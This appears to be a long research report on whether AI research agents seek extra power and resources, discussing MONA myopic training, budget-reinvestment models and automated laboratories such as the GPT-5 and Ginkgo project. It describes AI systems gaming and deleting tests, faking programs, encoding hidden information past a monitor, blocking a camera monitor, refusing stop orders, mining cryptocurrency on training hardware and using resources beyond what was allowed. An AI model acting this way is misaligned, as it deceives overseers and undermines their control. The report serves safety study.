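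By the paper's Theorem 3.1, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent acting at step i has an instrumental control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the task, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the state, the immediate reward and the approval at step i. Whether the agent is still running at the next step is part of a later state, so MONA also removes the incentive to prevent a later shutdown. The incentive could return, however, if the overseer approved of actions because they kept the agent running.

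Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and in the multi-step kind, at least two steps are useless without each other. Gaining power is often like this. For example, a stolen password earns nothing until the agent uses it. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, keeping the rewards the same and changing only the planning horizon used in training.

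In the first setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded the code for passing the tests, and rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected how it learned.

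The second setting tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. One model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that rewrite. The applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, but nationality predicted it every time, so the model had an incentive to pass the nationality on. A monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor rarely penalised these summaries. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality,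 and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The threat of a penalty does not explain the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so a code was easier to learn.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is the most relevant to horizon length. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. Each box adds 1 to the agent's reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera lowers the reward slightly at first and raises it only when the second box goes in. The fully short-sighted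 MONA agent did not block the camera, but the agent learned to do so as the researchers lengthened the horizon.

They also added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. With more errors, the agent itself had to look further ahead to do the job properly. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to learn to block the camera. An intermediate horizon excludes all rewards beyond a certain step, whereas a discount rate only shrinks them. It gives a less clean separation than a single-step horizon, because the actions the agent expects to take in the next few steps still affect its current one.

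The two settings that used a language model had only two steps each, and the third, which had longer sequences, was a toy environment. These results show that the effect the theorem predicts can occur in practice, but not how large it would be in an agent that runs a laboratory for a month.

### The limits of approval

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing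 it. In normal science, the accepted theory and methods help with that judgement, so an overseer may be able to see why most useful experiments are worth running. The losses would be greatest when an experiment looks odd but is right for reasons that only become clear much later.

Waiting for the results and basing approval on them can bring back the original problem. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the model, which then made the loan decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy detected the hint. They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safer end, overseers ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. At the other end, overseers watch the whole task play out and reward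 what worked, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This is awkward for experimental science, where people normally judge a line of work by its results. Managers can count the results of a batch as part of the immediate reward if they can check the whole batch as a single step. They can also use earlier results to decide what to approve next. But they can't go back and reward an agent for a January experiment that led to a discovery in June. If they did, the agent would gain from anything it could do in January to make the June results look good, including winning a larger budget.

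The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval, as Theorem 3.1 shows. It could make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. In the battery laboratory, that means overstating how promising a mixture looks, and if the manager responds with more cells, the agent has gained power as a by-product of seeking approval. Letting the agent explain its proposals would help an honest manager understand them, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make this kind of hacking more likely. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, which means more decisions to approve.

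Software could do some of the approving, if it can learn to imitate a good overseer. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original experiments, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of runs, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did, and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model that estimated how likely each action was to lead to good behaviour or to a hack. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the poor result may reflect too little training. The absence of hacking is not very reassuring either, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has had little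 chance to show whether it would cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring for it. They thought MONA would become worthwhile once agents could hide what they were doing, and described it as necessary but not sufficient at that point.

### Does training on longer tasks lengthen an agent's objective?

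Developers have a commercial reason to train agents on longer and longer tasks, which might make the agents care about more distant results. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon in training was enough to make the agent disable the camera. But that agent did little more than calculate the best action for a given horizon, so its objective could hardly differ from the one the researchers gave it. A language model learns its goals less directly, and those goals could cover a longer or shorter period than its training tasks.

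An AI's goals could extend far into the future even if it was not trained on long tasks. Carlsmith points out that a developer might train a model to be harmless and end up with one that wants to minimise harm in the distant future. Farquhar and colleagues likewise accept that a model with a settled character might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. But a model could also learn to finish a week-long task by caring only about that task, and not about what happens the following week.

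Recent tests show models taking steps early in a task that help them later in the same task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. In one case, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information it was not supposed to have about the tests it would later have to pass. The benefit came before the task ended, so the case doesn't show that the model had goals that extended beyond the task. METR also thinks that evaluation prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

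A more direct experiment would train otherwise similar models on tasks of different lengths, then offer each one more computing power after the current task in exchange for a slightly lower score on it. If models trained on longer tasks accepted more often, that would be evidence that longer tasks give models objectives that extend beyond the task. Without such evidence, the managers of the electrolyte programme can't assume that an agent trained on six-day tests has no objectives beyond the next six days.

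## Does control over budgets and equipment give an AI reasons to acquire more?

Control over a budget gives an AI agent a reason to acquire more if the agent can enlarge the budget and a larger one would raise its score. Many jobs that involve spending money don't meet both conditions. The managers of the electrolyte programme could let their agent spend a fixed budget by choosing which mixtures go into its 240 cells a month. They could let it reallocate the budget, for example by giving up 40 cells to pay for computing time. Or they could let it enlarge the budget by winning grants, selling data to a battery company or booking another group's test channels.

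### Spending, reallocating and enlarging

A budget is fixed only if nothing the agent does can change it. If the scheduling software accepts false bookings, the budget isn't fixed, even if the managers have written "240 cells" in the agent's instructions.

An agent that can reallocate a fixed budget can still gain power, because some purchases add more capacity than others. A coin cell is scrap after its six-day test, but a second robot would last for years and could be used for any test. The agent could therefore expand its capacity by moving money from cells to robots. It could also spend the money on a showy demonstration to impress the funder. If it divides the test channels among several groups but its score counts only one group's findings, it has a reason to take channels from the others, and can do so without breaking any rule. Managers can avoid most of these problems by granting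 the agent cells rather than money and by deciding for themselves how groups share equipment.

The power to enlarge a budget matters only if the extra capacity is useful. In the payback model, an acquisition takes k rounds of work and raises later yields by a fraction g. If g is zero, the agent never recovers those rounds, however long the programme lasts. Even an agent with a hundred-year horizon would have no reason to buy a second robot if the laboratory's staff could analyse only 240 cells a month. It would have a reason to seek more staff time, because that is the bottleneck. Identifying a programme's bottleneck can therefore help managers anticipate what an agent might try to acquire.

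*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more general version of this point. Suppose Π₁ is the set of plans open to an agent now, and Π₂ is a larger set that includes all of them. If the old plans remain available at no extra cost and are worth as much as before, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of plan π and "sup" means the highest value the agent can reach or approach. Extra resources can't make the agent's best plan worse, but they may not make it any better. Acquiring them also takes time and may provoke a response from other people, in which case the old plans don't keep their value.

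### Reinvestment

The payback model let the agent expand only once. An agent that controls a budget may be able to expand repeatedly, using each gain to help pay for the next. Suppose, as before, that the laboratory starts at 100 assays a round and each expansion takes two rounds, during which it runs none. Each expansion now raises the current throughput by half. After n expansions, a programme of T rounds yields a total of

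100 × (T − 2n) × 1.5ⁿ

Over ten rounds, the agent does best with two expansions, which leave six rounds at 225 assays each, or 1,350 in total. Three expansions give the same total. Over 20 rounds, it does best with seven expansions, which take up 14 rounds and raise throughput to about 1,709 assays a round, so the last six rounds yield about 10,250.

| Rounds | No expansion | One expansion | Repeated, each adding 50 assays a round | Repeated, each adding half of current throughput |
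|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 3,600 | 10,250 |

Doubling the length of the programme raises the benefit of the best plan from 35 per cent to more than 400 per cent. With these numbers, the best plan leaves roughly five rounds for assays, however long the programme is, and spends the rest on expansion. A manager who checked on the 20-round programme at the end of round 14 would find a laboratory with 17 times its original capacity and no results.

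With reinvestment, the first expansion still breaks even at six rounds, and a second is worthwhile only if the programme has more than eight rounds. A short horizon therefore protects against slow acquisitions just as well as it did without reinvestment.

A real laboratory would run out of floor space, staff and money well before it reached the more than 100 billion assays that the formula gives over 100 rounds. The table also shows a less extreme case, in which each expansion adds a fixed 50 assays a round. The best plan over 20 rounds then yields 3,600 assays, still 80 per cent more than with no expansion. Computing power probably compounds more easily than battery testing, because an agent that could earn money with rented computers could rent more the same day, whereas someone has to build and install a second robot.

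### When does an agent take resources it doesn't care about?

The reinvestment model assumes that the agent can expand without harming anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider whether an agent would take resources from places that people are using. They model the universe as a set of separate regions. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent chooses the plan that maximises the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

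Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent will often take resources from a region even if it doesn't care what happens there. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces extra ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, at least one of the best plans includes it. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

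They illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If a region doesn't count towards the score and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If the region does count, the agent burns its bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, the agent would destroy any pattern that the region's inhabitants wanted to keep.

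For the electrolyte agent, such a region could be another group's test bench. The agent's score doesn't depend on that group's work, and the bench's channels would give it more data. The theorem seems to imply that the agent would take the channels. But the proofs are easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, only the final state counts and the agent decides how long its plan runs, so it can wait as long as it likes for an acquisition to become useful. An electrolyte research agent with a deadline can't wait indefinitely. The model also allows one region to affect another only through the agent's resources, so a group that loses its channels can't complain to the managers and get the agent's other cells taken away. If it could, taking the channels would no longer be a net gain in resources. Finally,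 the model assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

They also discuss the objection that cooperation, too, is useful for almost any goal. In their model, an agent trades as long as trading brings it more than taking what it wants would. They think it is therefore reasonable to expect trade unless the machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The electrolyte agent is nowhere near that powerful.

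The theorems show that the agent takes something, but not how much. One extra booking and a takeover of the whole laboratory would both be consistent with the theorems. Thorstad finds the same gap in arguments from instrumental convergence. The reinvestment model suggests that the amount an agent takes depends largely on whether gains compound and how long the agent has to use them.

### Do human research managers maximise their budgets?

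Economists have argued for decades about whether people who run organisations try to enlarge their budgets. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argued that the heads of government bureaus try to maximise theirs. He thought a bigger budget would help officials who wanted a higher salary, a better reputation, more power or more output from their bureau. They can often get one because they know what their services cost, while the politicians who fund them don't.

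In Niskanen's model, a bureau offers its funder an amount of output for a total budget, and the funder accepts if the output is worth at least that much. Suppose every unit costs the same, but each is worth less than the one before by a fixed amount. The funder would do best to stop when the next unit is worth only what it costs. The bureau instead expands until total cost equals total value, which happens at exactly twice that output. If the ideal electrolyte programme would test 1,000 mixtures, a budget-maximising bureau would test 2,000, and the extra tests would cancel the entire net gain from the first 1,000.

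Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that managers care more about slack, the money left over after they have paid for the promised output, because they can spend it as they like. Niskanen later accepted this. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), argued that senior officials gain little from money that passes through to contractors or other agencies. He thought they would rather work in a small, prestigious unit than manage a large one. The point about slack also applies to AI. An electrolyte agent that could meet its target with 180 of its 240 monthly cells would have 60 left for purposes its managers might know nothing about, without enlarging its budget.

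Studies of academic laboratories suggest that larger ones gain less from additional money or people. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared Canadian researchers' funding with their publications and citations. Researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar, and those whose funding increased did not predictably have more impact afterwards. In *Research groups: How big should they be?* (2015), Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied 398 British life-science group leaders and found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. Neither study was an experiment, and publications are a crude measure of progress. But if the pattern is real, g falls as a laboratory grows, which limits reinvestment.

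The benefit of additional resources might fall more slowly for an AI system than for a human leader. A large group may suffer because its leader has too little time for each member, whereas an AI agent can run many copies of itself. A human leader who steals equipment also risks their career, while an agent may have little to lose.

Niskanen's officials want a bigger budget partly for personal reasons, such as salary and status. An AI agent has no salary, and its designers can try to remove its reason to want a bigger budget by changing how they score it, which funders can't do to a human official. But the agent, like the officials, may know better than its funders how much the work needs.

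### How often do current models seek power?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether current models take more than they need when they control a computer. They put seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in charge of a simulated Linux machine and gave them maintenance tasks in runs of ten, with up to 25 turns per task. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files would be seeking power if it also gave itself full administrator rights.

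Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In one condition, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed less than 70 per cent of the tests. In another, they warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third condition included both, and the fourth neither.

A language model read the transcripts and flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks. Human annotators agreed in 40 of these cases, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After this correction, the rates ranged from zero for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6 per cent. Many of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking. It could see the names of later tasks, took this as permission to start them, and made up the missing instructions. The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The language model flagged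 1 per cent of tasks when the instructions contained only the threat and 2 per cent when they contained neither the threat nor the other addition, though a difference this small could be chance.

To test whether the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can detect blatant cases, but it could still have missed subtle ones. The annotators checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that its other passes were correct. They had also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

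Some other failures were more common. OpenAI's two models often gamed the tests. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns to set up a server. GPT-5 mini couldn't compile the database program SQLite, so it wrote a fake version that gave the answers the tests expected. Some models also refused to stop. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. It reasoned that someone had stolen the code, because the alerts arrived as user messages rather than system messages.

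That suspicion is not absurd, but laboratory managers need a stop order that works. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Counting them as power-seeking would have raised the rates considerably for at least two of the models.

The low rates are weak evidence about research, where extra resources are often useful. In an electrolyte search, for example, almost every extra cell provides useful data. But more computing power hardly helps a model to configure a login service, so g was close to zero in many of these tasks, and the model had at most nine more tasks in which to use anything it gained. The payback model therefore predicts little power-seeking here, even from an agent that would take resources whenever this was worthwhile.

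Research tasks are also longer and harder. Models sought power 8.7 per cent of the time when a task took them 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent of the time when it took five or fewer, although Gemini's confusion may explain part of the difference. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing models on tasks that last days or weeks. The six models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 0.7 per cent, but even at that rate there would be three or four cases in a programme of 500 tasks.

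A more informative test would give an agent a search problem with a fixed number of assays, but also access to another project's unused assays. Researchers could then vary how much each extra assay would improve the agent's score. If the agent took more of the other project's assays when extra assays improved its score more, that would be good evidence that it was responding to an instrumental incentive.

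### Agents that took extra resources

A well-known early case is The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI released in 2024 to design machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes Sakana's account of what went wrong. When experiments exceeded their time limits, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it used nearly a terabyte of storage by saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update. In another, its code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened.

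The post treats these as examples of instrumental convergence, but a commenter who examined the released code disagreed. The time limit seems to have been in the experiment file, which the researchers had asked the system to edit, and the released instructions did not forbid changing the limit. The relaunching probably came from an ambiguous instruction about which command to run, and the checkpoints just wasted time and storage.

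The commenter had to infer some of this, because the screenshots Sakana published seem to come from an earlier version of the code. Still, the objection is convincing for the relaunching and the checkpoints, since neither helped the experiment. Extending the time limit did help, so the system may have had an instrumental reason to do it. But it is hard to call this power-seeking if nobody had told the system that the limit was a rule. The released version keeps the limit in a separate program that the system apparently can't modify, which is a much better way to enforce a budget.

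*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a case in which the boundaries were clearer. The team was training an agent called ROME when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team checked the alert times against its own records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass some of the firewall's protection.

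The agent's tasks neither asked for mining nor required it, so this was an unauthorised use of equipment. It is less clear that the agent had an instrumental reason to mine. Cryptocurrency would not obviously have helped it pass programming tests, and mining diverted computing power from its own training. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of training the agent to use tools. If so, an agent can misuse resources even when they cannot raise its score.

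In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Wiblin describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a more obvious reason to acquire more. The model was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that the task required GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output, then searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. The managers of the electrolyte programme would face the same problem if their agent ran out of cells and found an unlocked test channel. Wiblin thinks limits on computing power are the main reason models in mid-2026 might set up unauthorised copies of themselves, because developers usually expect models to finish a task before their credits run out.

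METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for "overreach", which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines to include acquiring or using resources an agent was not meant to have. More than half of the cases also involved deception, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR selected the cases from its own tests, company reports and public documents, so they show what agents sometimes do but not how often. Taking extra computing power is only one form of overreach. None of the six incidents described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) involved it, although in one, agents used an internal software repository as a message board.

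METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that a deployment that was very hard to shut down would become substantially harder to rule out within months as the agents improved.

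## Does running physical experiments add a motive or only a means?

Running physical experiments mostly adds a means. A robot arm changes what an AI agent can do, but not what raises its score. Suppose managers replaced the electrolyte agent's robot with a technician, who built the cells from the agent's weekly list of mixtures and reported the readings. A 241st cell would be harder to get, but the agent would have just as much reason to want it because its score would still depend on the data.

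Robots matter because they can make power easier to acquire. In the payback model, an agent that used its robots to install extra equipment in one round instead of two would break even after three rounds rather than six. In a ten-round programme where a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on it, the chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile would also fall from 50 to 22 per cent.

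In a causal influence diagram, robots add arrows from the agent's decision to facts about the world, but not from those facts to the score. An instrumental control incentive needs both, so a robot can create one only where the facts already affect the score. Suppose another group keeps an idle test station in the next room. Data from it would always have helped the agent, but the agent had no way to collect them. Once the managers give the agent a mobile robot, it gains a formal incentive to control the station, although its goal is the same. To predict what an agent might do with a new robot, managers can therefore ask what would already have been useful to it.

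An agent without robots can still get people to move things for it, so its lack of robots protects a laboratory only to the extent that those people judge its requests well.

### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo laboratory

An experiment published in February 2026 shows that an agent can do useful laboratory work with very limited control over machines. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that people operate remotely through software. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this process, chemists break open bacteria to extract their protein-making machinery (the extract is called lysate), then add DNA encoding the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids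 and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much protein it has made.

The work took six months and six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the total at more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give similar totals for the project but attribute only 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds. The cost of a gram of protein fell by 40 per cent, from the previous best of $698 to $422, and the yield rose by 27 per cent.

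GPT-5 chose which of the available ingredients to use in each recipe and how much of each to add. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The model also analysed the results, kept a laboratory notebook and suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 away from that work so that it would explore recipes instead of debugging robots.

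Before each plate was run, software checked that the ingredients were in stock and that the design matched a template, which fixed the plate's layout, controls, number of copies and permitted volumes. Not every design passed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

People prepared the DNA, lysate and stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes. In the first round, GPT-5's notebook flagged variation of more than 40 per cent between copies of the same mixture on some plates. Staff reformulated several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the staff's work makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the model. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had a computer, internet access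 and a paper describing the previous best recipe, but staff had also just improved the DNA and lysate.

Smith and colleagues describe the project as a step towards automating what Kuhn called "normal science". It fits his description well because the field already agreed on the goal and how to measure success.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well. On the other, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer solution to make room for more of its other ingredients, and the mixtures exceeded the total volume allowed. The researchers then added a software check for this. Smith and colleagues treat both flaws as hallucinations, and the second may have been an unintentional error of a few microlitres. Still, the volume limit ruled out the recipe the model had chosen, and the limit was reliably followed only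 once software enforced it.

GPT-5 had no control over the laboratory's schedule. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. An agent that could rearrange the queue might have had a reason to put its own plates ahead of other people's.

### When the score is an instrument reading

Running physical experiments can add a motive as well as a means, most clearly when agents have to measure something. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes PhyBench, a simulated laboratory where agents are given apparatus but no procedure and have to measure quantities such as the stiffness of a spring. It contrasts this with ordinary robot tasks, which succeed when objects end up in the right place. In an experiment, "manipulation is only the means" to a correct conclusion. The designers of a simulation know the correct value and can score an agent's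 answer against it. In a real laboratory nobody knows the answer in advance, so managers usually have to score the agent on what the instruments read.

An agent that can handle the instruments as well as choose the recipes then has two ways to raise its score:

- recipe → protein → reading → score
- instrument settings → reading → score

The managers want the system to raise the reading by making more protein. But the system also has an instrumental control incentive over the measuring instrument, because changing its settings could raise the reading without making more protein.

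The Ginkgo figures show how large the effect could be. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein in it. For the previous best recipe, a litre cost $1,676 and contained about 2.4 grams, which gives $698 a gram. A reading 65 per cent too high would have cut the reported cost to about $422 a gram without any change to the recipe. One way to get such a reading would be to dilute the standards, which are wells containing known amounts of purified protein that the laboratory uses to convert brightness into grams. If the standards were at 60 per cent of their labelled strength, every other well would appear to contain about two-thirds more protein than it did.

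GPT-5 couldn't do this, because people made the standards and the template reserved three columns of each plate for them. The model could still have raised the reading indirectly, by using an ingredient that glowed green by itself. Nothing suggests that it tried this, and the laboratory had some protection because it took a first reading of each plate before incubation, when the mixtures hadn't yet made any protein. The researchers also ran the product of one of the best recipes on a gel, which shows protein without relying on its glow.

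Even this incentive comes from the score and not from the robots. Software agents scored on tests can tamper with the tests, as GPT-5.2 did when it deleted a test script. But physical research makes the problem harder to avoid, because the robots that do the experiments can often reach the measuring instruments. Similarly, the agent in Camera Dropbox could block its monitor with the boxes it was meant to push.

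Control of the instruments also undermines the usual reason for trusting an automated laboratory, which is that measurements test its model's predictions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that searches for thin films with useful electrical properties. If its model predicts that a film will conduct well but the film measures badly, the laboratory discards it. This check works only if the measurement is independent of the model. If the agent that proposed the film also calibrates the meter, a good reading is much weaker evidence that the film conducts well.

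An independent reading can still mislead. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that the measured quantity may be a poor stand-in for the property that matters, and that results may not hold outside the range tested. Both problems arose at Ginkgo without any tampering. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre on the small-well plates, about 40 per cent of another top recipe's yield there. When the researchers used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a gel.

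Interpreting results also leaves room for error. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes a case from the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. In 2023 its researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. An agent scored on how many new materials it found would have a reason to count ambiguous results as successes, even if it never operated an instrument.

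The electrolyte programme's managers could remove much of this incentive by keeping the calibration of their test channels out of the agent's control. They could also retest its best mixtures on separate equipment and count only the retested results. The agent would then gain little from a false reading on its own channels.

### From a fixed menu to a general-purpose laboratory

The power an agent can gain by physical means depends on how much of the laboratory it can operate. From fewest options to most, it might submit designs from a fixed menu, write machine code for one instrument, order materials, or run a general-purpose laboratory.

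Most automated laboratories are near the bottom of this range. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that many only choose values, such as temperatures and concentrations, within limits people set in advance. GPT-5 worked this way at Ginkgo. People can examine every option before the agent sees it, but not every combination of options.

An agent can have a lot of scientific freedom without much control over machines. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. Researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. The system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) reports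 that it needs minimal human input. It has more control over the science than GPT-5 had, since GPT-5's goal was fixed, but choosing a new question about yeast doesn't give it control over a new machine.

*Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge*, by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues at Chalmers, describes a database that stores every hypothesis, experiment and result in a standard vocabulary. Someone who doubts a result can use such a record to trace it back to the experiment.

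An agent that can write machine code has more options than one that picks from a menu, because it can change how an instrument runs as well as what goes into it. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) extended Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that had previously concentrated on generating hypotheses. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the extended system reaches physical experiments through detailed protocols and machine-level code.

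In one test, Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin solid layers from hot gases. They wanted a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials that combine metals with carbon or nitrogen. The system designed a recipe, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended one, though its atomic structure still needs confirming. They also used Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, to adapt growth recipes to the equipment available. Adapting them took minutes, and the recipes produced three different single-layer semiconductors at the first attempt.

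This is a very different use of a laboratory from running tens of thousands of mixtures, as Ginkgo did. If an agent's recipes usually work first time, extra reactor time adds less to its results, so it has less reason to acquire any. Some of the work didn't involve operating any equipment. Co-Scientist used a small number of images to predict the patterns that engineered bacteria would form as they spread, and its predictions matched then-unpublished measurements.

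Managers can check the code that controls laboratory equipment before it runs. In the laboratory described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), agents powered by a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 first test commands on a virtual copy of the equipment. In supervised runs, a person then approves the script. The approval covers only the script that passed the checks, so an agent cannot get approval for one script and run another.

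An agent that can order materials has further options, because a new material can give the same instrument a different use. GPT-5 could only suggest purchases. Ginkgo's staff asked it to rank its suggestions, bought those that were available and added them to the ingredients it could use. Several were in the best recipes. Letting GPT-5 place orders itself would have saved the staff some work, but it could also have bought an ingredient that glowed. In the electrolyte programme, an agent with purchasing rights could order parts for a second robot.

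At the top of the range, an agent chooses how to combine many instruments. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-6 Astra to build a virtual model of a laboratory, plan its workflows and call the tools that controlled its equipment, including a robot arm on a rail. The control software supplied the basic commands for each device but no map of where things were. Researchers at Princeton University built a smaller robotic laboratory that made graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, and then very thin transistors. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) reports that the Princeton laboratory planned, ran and revised its experiments without human intervention.

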